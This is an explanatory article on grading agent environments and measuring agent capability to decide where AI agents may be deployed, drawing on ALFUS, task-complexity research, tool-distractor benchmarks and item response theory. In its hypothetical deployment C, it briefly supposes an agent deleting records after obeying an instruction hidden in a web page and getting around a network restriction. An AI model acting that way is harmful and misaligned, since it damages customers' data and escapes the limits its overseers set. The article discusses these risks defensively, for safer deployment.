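# Matching AI agent deployments to measured capability: environment complexity, capability margins and deployment gates

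## Agents, environments and the question of where to deploy

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by calling tools that read or change something outside itself. Businesses and public bodies use agents to answer customers, search records and write software. An agent that works well in one setting may fail in another that has more tools, unfamiliar work, people trying to trick it, or irreversible actions. One possible remedy is to grade the difficulty of each setting before an agent enters it, measure the agent's ability on the same scale, and use the gap between the two to decide where the agent may work. This proposal has no settled name, and its parts come from psychometrics (the theory of mental testing), robotics, AI evaluation, computer security and safety engineering.

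### Agents and tools

Researchers have never agreed on what counts as an agent. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces the word in AI to a 1973 paper on computing and quotes a 1999 textbook on the lack of a universally accepted definition. Companies that sell agents also define them differently. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two of these definitions. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A fixed script that books flights, with a language model filling in the forms, would meet OpenAI's definition but probably not Anthropic's, because the script, not the model, determines what happens next.

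Bent would count a system as an agent only if it has a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, pursues a goal through multi-step planning, and keeps some record of the environment's state between interactions. A basic chatbot lacks the first of these, and arguably so does an assistant that only searches files and writes drafts. This definition is too strict for deciding where to deploy a system, because an assistant that only reads can still open the wrong file or mislead the person who relies on it. A definition that covers reading the environment as well as changing it is more useful here.

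In October 2026 the US agencies responsible for technical standards (NIST), signals intelligence (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity (CISA) published their own definition. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes systems that "autonomously execute actions in service of a specified goal" and that typically combine a model with scaffolding, the software that equips the model with tools. The document calls them "SI agents", where "SI" stands for super intelligence but does not indicate a level of ability. An executive order of September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*.

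A tool is a function the agent can call to fetch information from outside or to send something out. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) counts as tools the interfaces programs use to exchange requests, the command line, and other agents. The agent chooses which tool to call, when to call it, and what arguments to give it, such as a customer number and a refund amount.

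*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) formalizes the agent's working cycle. The agent holds an internal state *s*, its current picture of the situation. Given a user's instruction *u*, a policy function Δ (in practice the language model) picks the next action, *a* = Δ(*u*, *s*). The action produces an observation, such as a search result or an error message, which a perception function Π uses to update the state before the cycle repeats. The environment, rather than Δ or Π, determines which observation an action produces, and that observation shapes the agent's later choices. Two agents with the same Δ and Π can therefore reach very different outcomes in different environments.

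### Environments, deployments and permission

An agent's environment is everything it can observe or affect, including tools, data, credentials (the passwords and keys that open other systems), people and other software. Access determines what belongs to the environment, regardless of what the operator intended. If a coding agent holds a key that also opens the payroll system, that system is part of its environment even if none of its tasks involve payroll. A configured agent is a model together with its surrounding software, tools and permissions, and a deployment is one configured agent working in one environment. The same model can be used in thousands of deployments.

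Some environments are much easier to describe than others. Hong and colleagues distinguish general-purpose agents, which take on open-ended tasks with broad tools such as a command line, from domain-specific agents such as an airline's reservation assistant. The assistant can look up tickets and issue refunds, but it cannot browse the internet or run arbitrary code. Grading in advance looks far more feasible for the airline, because someone can list everything the assistant can do.

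A chatbot's mistake has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent with permission to act can carry out its own mistakes. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework written at ExxonMobil, uses separate five-level scales for what an agent can do and what its owner allows it to do. Reviewers choose a permitted level no higher than the assessed capability level, based on the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the agent's actions, and who would answer for them. If the risk is unacceptable even at the lowest level, where a person starts every task by hand, the application needs a redesign. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, who wrote the framework, compare this to employment, where an employee may be able to do something and still need approval first.

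The risk of giving an agent a particular permission can depend on where the agent is deployed. Zheng and colleagues regard a change to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions of the code, as reversible, but a command to an industrial chemical process as irreversible. Wang and colleagues write that a research laboratory might permit an agent to adjust medication dosages automatically, while a hospital might consider this unsafe.

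*ARC* (2026), a governance proposal for robots, defines capability as a property of the system and permission as a relation between the system and its context. A robot's ability to work autonomously in a warehouse therefore does not give it permission to do so in a care home. *ARC* also claims that the robot's capability is the same in both buildings, which seems too strong. The hardware and training stay the same, but the success rate may not, since a care home contains frail people and involves requests that would not arise in a warehouse. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability to do X exactly when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". Applying that account still requires specifying the setting in which the system tries. If success rates were the same in every setting, only the stakes would differ,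 and there would be little point in grading settings by what they demand.

Operators can also adjust permission on its own. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows how a developer could vary an example agent's autonomy while keeping its model, tools and environment fixed. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to limit an agent's access to what its intended tasks require, the old security principle of least privilege. An operator whose agent is not good enough for a setting can therefore look for a better agent, require more human approval, or narrow the setting.

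### Three example deployments

Three invented deployments, A, B and C, show how much settings can differ.

In deployment A, an agent reads an organisation's internal archive and drafts replies to enquiries. It cannot send them, so a member of staff reads, corrects and sends each one. On Zheng and colleagues' scale, this agent only gives advice, but advice can still make a human decision worse. For example, a tired reader may approve a draft that quotes an outdated contract or discloses another client's affairs.

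In deployment B, a customer-service agent reads incoming email and issues refunds up to a cap without approval. Anyone with an email address can send it text. Hong and colleagues give a rule of this kind as an example, "refunds above $50 require approval", and note that an attack or an honest mistake can break it. A cap on each refund also doesn't limit the number of refunds, so the largest possible loss depends on a further limit that the operator may have forgotten to set.

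In deployment C, a coding agent has open access to the internet and credentials for the live production database that handles customers' orders. It can read pages written by strangers and run commands that alter, delete or expose records, so no one can list in advance everything it might do.

C is probably the most demanding deployment, but the order of A and B is less clear, so the labels are not a reliable ranking. Answering a legal enquiry from forty years of correspondence, as in A, may take far more skill than approving a refund for a broken kettle, as in B, but the agent in B moves money and takes letters from strangers.

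### The six premises

Much of the evidence about an agent's ability comes from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that represents a task or ability and that a community of researchers shares to compare models. The metric usually condenses performance into one number. Benchmarks for agents also need something for the agent to act on, such as a mock shop or a copy of a code repository, and a program that checks the outcome. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) treats a benchmark as a protocol that needs maintenance, including a new audit whenever the task files, the checking program or the scoring rule changes. Without this upkeep, an agent might earn its score through a shortcut, such as reading answers left on the test machine.

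A benchmark for agents is thus a small environment of its own, and anyone who uses the score to choose a workplace is reasoning from one environment to another. The psychometric term for what this requires is predictive validity, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) explains as the question whether a score predicts performance in real deployment. The proposal to match agents to settings needs predictive validity and a good deal more. Written out, it has six premises:

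1. Assessors can order environments by features they know in advance, such as the number of steps, tools and interdependencies.
2. They can measure an agent's ability on the same scale, much as a school test can place pupils and questions on one scale.
3. The capability margin, which is the agent's ability level minus the demand level of the task, predicts how reliably the agent will succeed.
4. The prediction survives attack, for instance by someone who hides instructions in text that the agent reads.
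5. The failures that remain have a bounded cost.
6. The agent stays inside the environment that the assessors graded.

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the highest complexity level *k* at which SR(*k*), the share of tasks at that level that the agent completes, exceeds a chosen threshold *H*. This definition relies on the ordering, the shared scale and the prediction. It is attractive because a manager could compare an agent's level directly with the complexity of a job. But the level makes sense as a boundary only if success declines as complexity rises. An agent that passes at level 6 but fails at level 4 would receive a 6, and someone might then give it level-4 work.

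How much each premise matters depends on the deployment. In A, a person stands between the agent and the outside world, so a poor prediction does little harm as long as that person reads attentively, and the case for deployment rests mostly on the limited harm a failure can do. The case for deploying C needs all six premises. C's agent could have a comfortable margin on every task in the queue and still delete customer records because of an instruction on a web page, and one such deletion might outweigh a thousand successes. The agent might also get around a network restriction, and its earlier scores would then be evidence about a different environment from the one it is in. Makers of automated vehicles face a similar problem when they state an operational design domain, the conditions under which they intend the vehicle to drive itself.

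### Competence and dangerous capability

In the six premises, capability means competence, the ability to do the assigned work. Rising competence is a reason to widen an agent's scope, so one that handles small refunds dependably might be given a higher refund limit. Developers and regulators also measure dangerous capability, the ability to do serious harm, which is a reason for more restriction as it rises. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives examples including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, and forms of autonomy that make loss of control more likely. Some developers set capability thresholds at which they require stronger safeguards.

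An operator cannot decide whether to widen or narrow an agent's permissions just from a report that its "capability" has gone up, because the same test result can support either choice. If the agent in deployment C becomes much better at finding flaws in software, it becomes more useful to the programmers it works for, but also better able to get past the restrictions around it. *ARC* makes the related point that a more capable robot can cause more harm without appropriate authorisation, so the more autonomy an operator wants for it, the more evidence the operator should have to supply.

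Assessing dangerous capability also requires different evidence from assessing competence. A competent agent has to succeed nearly every time, and underestimating it merely keeps a good agent on lesser work. With a dangerous capability, a single success may be enough to cause harm, so underestimating the agent is the more serious error. An agent that breaks into a test server on one attempt in twenty would be too unreliable for security testing but still a serious hazard. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that current tests generally cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It also calls for separate study of propensity, the tendency of a system to use what it can do.

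(The word competence has another use in this literature. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* applies it to the possession of a capability, as against performance, its successful display. Here it means ability at the assigned work.)

### Existing standards and the nearest proposal

No published standard appears to combine these pieces. The engineering association IEEE is developing two that come close. The *Standard for Benchmarking and Performance Metrics of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents* would set common metrics and reporting rules, and the *Standard for Framework and Technical Requirements of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025) would specify a technical framework.

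NIST, the American standards institute, has addressed several parts of the problem separately. Its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) covers voluntary guidelines, open protocols, and research on agent identity and security. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* asked the public, among other things, how to constrain and monitor an agent's access in its deployment environment. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), Google called for agent-specific benchmarks in its reply, and Princeton called for reliability evaluation protocols. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that covers language models and agents, says that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a customisable framework for assessing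 the real-world effects of AI systems. NAAIMES (2026), in a best-practice document on AI evaluation, excludes agents because their reliability, their scaffolding and the sandboxes that contain them during tests raise additional methodological questions.

The closest published proposal is a company draft about healthcare robots. *CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) profiles what each task requires and compares that with what the robot has demonstrated. It calls the result a Capability Margin, but rejects subtraction for most dimensions. The difference *C* − *R* between the demonstrated level *C* and the required level *R* is meaningful only if the steps on the scale are equal, and ratings from 1 to 4 only rank performances. Subtraction also encourages people to add up the differences across dimensions, which would let excellent navigation offset poor fall detection. *CRAB-H* therefore requires *C*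 ≥ *R* on every critical dimension it certifies, and uses subtraction only for physical quantities such as force or response time. If assessors cannot agree closely enough on how to score a dimension, it uses operational controls, such as human oversight or a restricted environment, instead of certifying that dimension.

Eide and Holt's worked example is the transfer of a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. Fall detection must reach level 4 out of 4, which means detecting an imbalance of more than 8 degrees and starting to support the patient within 150 milliseconds. For force control, they require at least 20 complete trial transfers, and they point out that 20 transfers without a failure are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of about 14%. They tested no robot against these requirements and do not claim to have validated the thresholds.

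## What makes an environment complex

To rank environments in advance, assessors have to decide whether to rank them by complexity, difficulty or stakes, which are easy to confuse. Complexity consists of features of the environment that can be described without referring to a particular agent, such as the number of steps or tools. Difficulty is how often a given solver, human or machine, fails. Stakes are how much harm a failure would cause.

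The difficulty of a task does not determine how much harm a mistake could do. Wiring a company's entire cash balance takes one step, and nearly any agent could fill in the form, but a wrong account number might lose the money for good. Most people who try a very hard chess puzzle fail, and the failure does them no harm. Complexity does not determine difficulty either. Guessing a stranger's password is a single step that almost always fails, while a large payroll run involves thousands of linked calculations that ordinary software gets right every month.

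Beckmann and Goode (2017) make the same distinction in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, which concerns how people learn to control simulated systems. They treat complexity as a property of the task and the situation, and difficulty as dependent on the person. The situation matters because the same task is more demanding for someone who cannot look back at a log of earlier decisions. People can also do better than the complexity suggests, for example when a simulation has a familiar cover story and they rely on what they already know instead of exploring it. Their scores are then a poor measure of their ability to explore. A coding agent has a similar advantage in a public repository if its training data included that repository.

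### Wood's three kinds of task complexity

Wood's *Task complexity* (1986) proposed a general model in which every task has products, required acts and information cues, and complexity has three dimensions. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct steps, coordinative complexity with the interdependence between them, and dynamic complexity with uncertainty or change in the surroundings.

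Renaming two hundred files by hand involves almost only component complexity, because no act affects another. Finding a meeting time for six busy people takes far fewer acts, but each choice restricts the others. If the six keep changing their calendars during the search, the task also has dynamic complexity. A step count is the easiest of these measures to obtain, but by that measure renaming the files is much more complex than scheduling the meeting.

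### ALFUS: grading missions and environments for unmanned vehicles

Roboticists made an early and unusually thorough attempt to grade environments for machines. In 2003, practitioners from more than 20 US government organisations attended the first of a series of NIST workshops on unmanned vehicles. They published the terminology for the resulting framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), in 2004 and its metrics in 2007.

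*Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (Huang, Messina and Albus, 2007) describes a vehicle's capability along three axes: the complexity of the missions it can perform, the complexity of the environments in which it can perform them, and its independence from human operators. The group began with autonomy levels, which people usually take to mean how little human help a machine needs. A washing machine needs no help during a wash cycle, but nobody would call it highly autonomous, so this meaning was too narrow.

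Four groups of metrics describe mission complexity. One covers the structure of the mission, including how many levels of subtasks it has, how many vehicles take part, how many kinds of knowledge it requires and how many tasks run at once. The others cover collaboration (such as how many channels vehicles use to share data), planning, and situational awareness. However, some of these metrics describe the vehicle or the stakes rather than the mission's complexity. The share of a mission that a vehicle can perform without a prior plan depends on the vehicle, and the "safety and risk levels" that count towards task complexity measure the stakes.

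Human independence is easier to measure. Its metrics include the fraction of mission time that operators spend intervening, the fraction of the plan that people write beforehand, and the level at which operators give orders, from assigning a whole mission to controlling individual motors. Operator workload is another metric, though Huang and colleagues admit that evaluators may judge it differently.

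For environmental complexity (EC), the central idea is a "solution ratio", which compares all the choices open to the vehicle with those that serve the mission:

EC = (number of possible choices) / (number of correct choices)

In a flat, empty field every direction is acceptable, so EC = 1. If no choice is correct, EC is infinite. However, the ratio may be 1 for a vehicle on either a wide or a narrow bridge, even though the narrow one is harder to cross. Huang and colleagues therefore add a five-level rating, which runs from open ground, through clearances of about 5% of the vehicle's width, to bridges too narrow for the vehicle. Other metrics measure how fast the surroundings change and how much of them the vehicle can recognise. A draft catalogue lists measurable conditions such as soil type, weather and the number of obstacles per square kilometre.

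This approach is not quite system-independent, although it is described that way. The width of a bridge in metres is a property of the environment, but a clearance of 5% also depends on which vehicle is crossing.

In principle, the solution ratio would suit software agents fairly well. A form with three buttons, one of them right, has an EC of 3, while a command line accepts an effectively unlimited number of commands, only a few of which would complete the task. In practice, nobody can list all those commands or identify all the correct ones.

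#### Combining the scores

To score a mission, assessors choose the relevant metrics and their weights, break the mission into subtasks, score the lowest-level subtasks, and average the results upwards until each axis has a number. In a worked example from Huang and colleagues, the subtask of moving to a standoff position scores 6 on one metric, with a weight of 1, and 8 on another, with a weight of 1.2. Its composite score is

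(6 × 1 + 8 × 1.2) / 2 = 7.8

A true weighted average would instead divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1. With the formula as printed, a subtask that scored 10 on both metrics would get 11, above the scale's maximum of 10. Huang and colleagues list what the weights should add up to as one of their unsolved problems.

Averages also hide weak points. A vehicle with poor perception cannot carry out a sophisticated manoeuvre however well it plans, so in such cases Huang and colleagues would take the lower of the two scores. Eide and Holt raised the same concern about healthcare robots. The ALFUS group also considered combining all three axes into a single index but judged it oversimplified. Very different machines can have the same total. For example, scores of (5, 5, 5), (2, 5, 8) and (7, 2, 6) for mission, environment and independence all add up to 15.

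NIST's revised terminology, the *Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) Framework* (2008), does not require the steps between autonomy levels to be equal, or a higher level to include the requirements of the lower ones. A vehicle that qualifies for level 7 may therefore not meet the requirements for level 4.

#### What the group left open

Huang and colleagues left some problems with the axes themselves unsolved. They could not cleanly separate a mission's complexity from that of its environment, because every mission takes place in one, and they considered merging the two. They also disagreed about whether a mission is equally complex for a person and a machine, since the two may break it into different subtasks. They had no formulas for most of the environmental factors.

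The order in which two environments are graded can depend on the vehicle. A large vehicle can cross a ditch that stops a small one, but not a narrow bridge that the small one can cross. An environment's grade can also change over time. Clay that light vehicles cross easily can become nearly impassable after heavy rain.

Despite these gaps, ALFUS contains an early form of the capability margin. Huang and colleagues postulate that a mission's risk rises with the difference between the capability it requires and what the vehicle has, on any of the three axes. They add that some risk may remain even when the vehicle meets every requirement. They also imagine a database of graded tasks that someone facing a new situation could use to pick a vehicle with matching capability.

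Work on software agents is less advanced. In *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) classify agents' environments by eight attributes, including how much the agent can observe and how much depends on chance. They find good methods for checking whether a simulated environment works correctly, but consider the question of how to evaluate its complexity under-researched.

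### Counting steps across 43 benchmarks

*How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* is an attempt to put AI agents' tasks on one scale of complexity. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford collected 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks, analysed a sample of 10,288, and compared them with 1,016 occupations in the US labour market. They measured only component complexity, because they could not reliably estimate coordinative and dynamic complexity from benchmark descriptions.

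Their method starts from a record of what an agent did, click by click. A procedure groups the clicks into meaningful steps and arranges the steps in a tree. "Edit layout and theme", for example, might contain "adjust title fonts and sizes" and "switch between colour themes". The complexity of any step *v* in the tree is the number of finest steps beneath it:

complexity(*v*) = |*G* ∩ Desc(*v*)|

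Here *G* is the set of finest steps and Desc(*v*) is everything below *v*. If editing the layout involves only those two steps, its complexity is 2. Every step also counts as a task, so one recorded run provides tasks of several sizes. Grouping also removes some incidental details of how a task was carried out, so fifty clicks to resize fifty titles may count as a single step.

A step count taken from an agent's record depends partly on the agent, which may take detours that add steps the task did not need. The count also requires an agent to have tried the work, so an operator cannot use it to grade a new environment before any agent enters it. An assessor could avoid both problems by counting the steps in a written procedure, or reduce them by recording a competent person at work.

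To check the scale, the researchers asked a language model to compare descriptions of tasks from neighbouring levels and decide whether the higher-level task was more complex. The model agreed with the step count in 82.6% of comparisons. Guessing would produce agreement about half the time, so the count carries some information, but the two disagreed on roughly one pair in six. The sample appears to be small, but its size is unclear because the 10 pairs mentioned in the study cannot produce a figure of 82.6%. The model also saw only descriptions, so the result shows that two measures of apparent complexity mostly agree, but not whether either one predicts failure.

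#### The autonomy formula

These step counts supply the levels *k* in the study's definition of autonomy. If *V*ᵏ is the set of tasks with complexity *k*, and status(*v*) is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, then

SR(*k*) = (1/|*V*ᵏ|) Σ status(*v*), summed over the tasks in *V*ᵏ

Autonomy = max{*k* : SR(*k*) ≥ *H*}

Suppose the required success rate *H* is 80%, and an agent succeeds on 95%, 88%, 82% and 60% of tasks at levels 1 to 4, with lower rates beyond that. Its autonomy level is 3.

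In software engineering, where the agents did best, success dropped sharply as complexity rose. They handled more complex work in design. But *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* reports that agents struggled "particularly for simpler tasks" when finding information and coordinating with other people. An agent could therefore pass a high level and fail a lower one.

The researchers suggest using the curves to assign work. In their example, a user wants an agent to implement a reinforcement learning algorithm with an 80% chance of success. The relevant curve falls below 80% at that complexity, so they recommend splitting the job into simpler pieces. Splitting helps if someone checks each piece. Otherwise, errors accumulate, and five independent pieces that each succeed 90% of the time will all succeed only 59% of the time.

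#### Work that the benchmarks leave out

Most of the benchmark tasks involve programming, though computer and mathematical occupations account for only 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but makes up only 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3%. The benchmarks also concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and they mostly neglect dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* attributes the skew to convenience, since benchmark designers favour tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check.

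This gap also affects the autonomy levels. Outside computing, business and office work, most domains have few or no tasks with a complexity above 6. An agent cannot reach a level for which no tasks exist, so a low level in legal work may reflect a lack of tests rather than a weak agent. An operator deploying an agent in a law firm would therefore have little evidence of whether it is capable.

### More tools for the same task

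Several experiments test whether having more tools makes an environment harder. They keep the task the same, add tools it does not need, and check whether agents fail more often. Most use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. In the simplest setup, the model receives a description of every available tool each time it acts. These descriptions take up part of its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

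Small, older models choose tools somewhat less accurately when they have more to choose from. In *HumanMCP* (2026), the accuracy of three such models fell by about ten percentage points when the list grew from 10 tools to 100, with Gemini 2.0 Flash dropping from 98.4% to 88.2%. The test measured whether the models chose the right tool, not whether they could complete a task with it.

Adding a few hundred irrelevant tools barely affects some stronger models. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 47 tasks in simulated apps, including messaging, shopping and share trading, and varied the number of irrelevant tools from none to the full set. The performance of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 fell markedly once there were more than 300 tools to choose from, while Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 largely held up. *GatewayBench* (2026) tested several competing gateways, the software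 that connects an agent to its tools. Through one of them, an agent running GPT-5.1 completed 52.3% of tasks with 158 irrelevant tools and 54.0% with 358. In the benchmark's main experiment, which used longer tool lists, performance did fall on some gateways.

An environment can offer more tools than a model's context window can hold. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) describes an agent built on a Qwen model that succeeded on 90% of tasks with 42 tools and again with 200. With 2,000 tools it could not run at all, because the tool descriptions overflowed the window. In "code mode", where the model writes short programs that call the tools, the same model succeeded on 100%, 90% and 90% of tasks at the three sizes. Each result rests on only ten tasks, so one task changes the score by ten percentage points, but the difference between 0% and 90% at 2,000 tools is too large to dismiss. The environment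 was the same in both cases, and only the software around the model changed.

Listing fewer tools can lower an agent's performance. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of the *ComplexMCP* tasks with every tool listed, 27.7% when a search step first picked the 60 tools that seemed most relevant to the request, and 13.5% when it picked 30. Li and colleagues think the search missed tools that the task required but the request did not mention. For example, sending a message in their simulated app may first require looking up the recipient's ID and unblocking the contact. Dependencies like these are coordinative complexity, which the number of available tools does not measure.

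Agents in the study also tended to assume a clean start. One agent, asked to buy something, did not check whether the cart was empty and paid for a banana left in it from earlier. Three human volunteers using the same tools through typed commands completed 93.6% of the tasks.

Results from *TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) suggest that assessors would learn more from the number of tools a task requires than from the number available. All the models did worse as tasks required more tools, with the steepest drop between three and five. This was not a controlled comparison, because the tasks that required five tools were different tasks from those that required three.

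#### One unnecessary tool

A single unnecessary tool can make some models much less accurate. *When Tools Get in the Way* (Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 500 easy questions, first with no tools and then with one tool that was related to the subject but useless for the question. For example, a model might have to name the planet closest to the Sun while it had a tool for looking up astronomical data. With the tool, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%.

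The results varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, GPT-OSS 20B fell from 95.8% to 94.6%, and Grok 4.1 Fast rose from 99.6% to 100%. Flash-Lite called the tool in only 7.8% of its attempts, so misuse of the tool cannot explain most of its failures. With no tool, it correctly identified an anemometer, but with a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that some models treat a tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised Flash-Lite's score to 64.4%.

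The experiment used single questions rather than agent tasks, and an agent that has to act may behave differently. Still, the result is a problem for grading environments by structural counts. Flash-Lite lost three-quarters of its answers when it went from no tools to one, a change that barely affects such a count.

The kind of irrelevant tool may also matter. In *ToolMenuBench* (2026), success ranged from 84.4% to 90.6% across six kinds of distractor, including near-duplicates of the right tool and tools from other domains. All these figures come from one method that filters the tool list before the agent sees it, so they allow comparison between kinds of distractor but don't measure how much harm distractors do. There is less evidence from real services. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) connects agents to real tool servers, and the best model passes 82.2% of its tasks, but the paper leaves experiments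 with distractors to future work.

#### Changing the domain

It is much harder to vary the application domain while holding the task fixed. Refunding an airline ticket involves different rules from refunding a kettle, so moving the agent from an airline to a retailer also changes the task.

The tool experiment by Paturi and colleagues partly isolates the environment's effect, because each question serves as its own control. With an unnecessary tool present, the median model correctly answered 91% of questions about measurement but only 37% of questions about indefinite integrals, for which the tool provided was a definite integral calculator. The effect was worst where the tool's purpose was closest to the question. But the best model in every domain answered all 50 questions correctly. The domain's effect therefore depends on the model, so an assessor can't add a fixed amount for it to an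 environment's grade.

Most of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, and results from Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 suggest that long tool lists are becoming less of a problem. A threshold such as "no more than 100 tools" would soon be out of date.

### Grading by structure or by performance

Because counts predict failure so unevenly, assessors might prefer to grade environments by how people or models perform in them. Beckmann and Goode object that this measures difficulty, not complexity. They raise the objection against their own field, where researchers had often called a feature a source of complexity because it correlated with poor scores. If assessors call an environment complex because agents fail in it, then "agents fail in complex environments" is true by definition and doesn't help anyone predict whether an agent will fail in the next environment where it might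 be deployed.

There is a good case for measuring complexity by performance. An operator wants to know whether the agent will fail, and trial runs give direct evidence of that, whereas any count of the environment's features is a guess about the causes of failure. The measure also stops being circular if assessors set the grades with one group of solvers and test them on another, which is roughly how ability scales work.

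Grades of this kind carry over only to solvers with similar strengths, as in the ditch and bridge examples. In the experiment with 2,000 tools, the environment would have been graded impossible based on the plain agent's results, but easy based on the same model's results in code mode. Such grades also require trials in the environment or a good copy of it. A structural description needs no trials and remains true of the environment when the model changes.

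Beckmann and Goode compared the performance of 294 university students on four simulated systems with different numbers of variables and relationships. Neither number was a good indicator of complexity. The largest number of influences on any single output was more promising, because a person has to keep all of those influences in mind at once. By this measure, a system of twenty switches that each control one lamp is simpler than a system of four switches that all affect the same temperature.

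Their study also suggests how to combine the two approaches. They derived a count from a theory about what people have to process at the same time, and only then used performance scores to test it. Assessors of agents could do the same. For example, they could predict that interdependence between tools causes more failures than the number of tools, then check this on agents and environments not used to set the grades.

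### The three deployments graded

Deployments A, B and C are invented, as are the details below, but they are plausible enough to show what effect each kind of grade would have.

| | A: drafts replies from an archive | B: issues refunds by email | C: coding agent with live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 (search, open, save draft) | 4 (read email, find order, refund, reply) | 3 (browser, command line, database) |
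| Steps in a typical job | About 20 | About 5 | From 1 to 50 or more |
| Dependence between steps | High: later letters amend earlier ones | Low: find the order, then apply the rules | High: code and database must change together |
| Change during the job | Little | Some: customers write again, parcels arrive | Constant: new orders keep coming in |

The tool count is useless here because it ranks C level with A and below B. A command line counts as one tool, although it can run almost any program. C ranks highest or ties for highest on the other three rows. A has more steps than B, and they depend more on one another, but B changes more during the job. Ranking A and B overall therefore requires deciding how much weight to give change relative to the number of steps, and the ALFUS group never found a principled way to set such weights.

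Ranking the deployments by agent performance gives a different order. They are invented, so no trial results exist, but *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* found agents strongest in software engineering and weak at retrieving information and dealing with other people. Based on those findings, many of C's everyday coding jobs would rank as easier than A's archive searches or B's exchanges with annoyed customers. Ranking by human performance would give yet another order, since an experienced archivist might find A easy but be unable to start on C.

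The profile in the table is therefore more useful to an operator than any ranking, because it shows what to test. A's operator should try enquiries whose answer depends on a late amendment to an old contract. B's operator should test what happens when a customer writes again while the first refund is still going through. C's operator should test whether the agent checks the current state of the database before changing it, since the *ComplexMCP* agents often did not.

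## Rating task demands and agent abilities on shared scales

A profile of an environment helps an operator decide what to test. To judge whether an agent is good enough for that environment, assessors also have to measure the agent on the same scales. Psychometricians have long rated exam questions and test-takers on a shared scale in this way.

### Item response theory

Their usual method is item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models of how people answer test questions, or items. In the simplest one, the Rasch model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the solver's ability θ and the item's difficulty *b*:

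P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

A solver whose ability (θ) equals the item's difficulty (*b*) has a 50% chance of success. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%. Neither θ nor *b* can be observed directly, so a program estimates both from records of which solvers answered which items correctly. Items that only strong solvers get right receive a high difficulty, and solvers who get those items right receive a high ability. More detailed models also estimate how sharply each item separates strong solvers from weak ones, and how often a weak solver gets it right by luck.

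Item response theory (IRT) estimates depend on which solvers are in the data. Suppose ten older language models fail both long multiplications and puzzles about folded paper. IRT would assign both kinds of item similarly high difficulty. If a newer model that can run code gets every multiplication right but still fails the puzzles, no single ability score on the old scale describes the model's results on both.

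Human populations change slowly enough for this to be tolerable, but Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that each generation of AI models is a new population. They cite two statistical analyses of language models' scores, published months apart, one of which found three underlying abilities and the other only one. Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) describe the practical drawbacks in *Scales++*. Of two IRT-based methods for shortening benchmarks, one needed full results from 319 models and the other from more than 5,000, and such methods assume that future models will fail where past ones did.

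Operators also cannot use ordinary IRT to estimate the difficulty of an item that nobody has attempted, and most of the emails that deployment B will receive have not been written yet.

### The general-scales method

Zhou and colleagues use 18 written rubrics to rate what each item requires, rather than estimating its difficulty from failures. Eleven rubrics cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and modelling other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two, atypicality and volume, cover things that make an item harder without requiring more of any ability. Atypicality is how unlikely the item is to have appeared online or in textbooks, and volume reflects how long a competent person would need. A nineteenth measure, unguessability, is the chance that a guess would be wrong, so it is 75% for a question with four options.

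Each rubric describes levels from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high), with three examples at each level. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(*l*−1) can answer an item at level *l*, or one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4. The levels match human success rates only loosely. For example, Zhou and colleagues suggest that the Sally-Anne test may be level 4 for modelling other minds, although most five-year-olds pass it. In that test, a person has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, because she did not see Anne move it.

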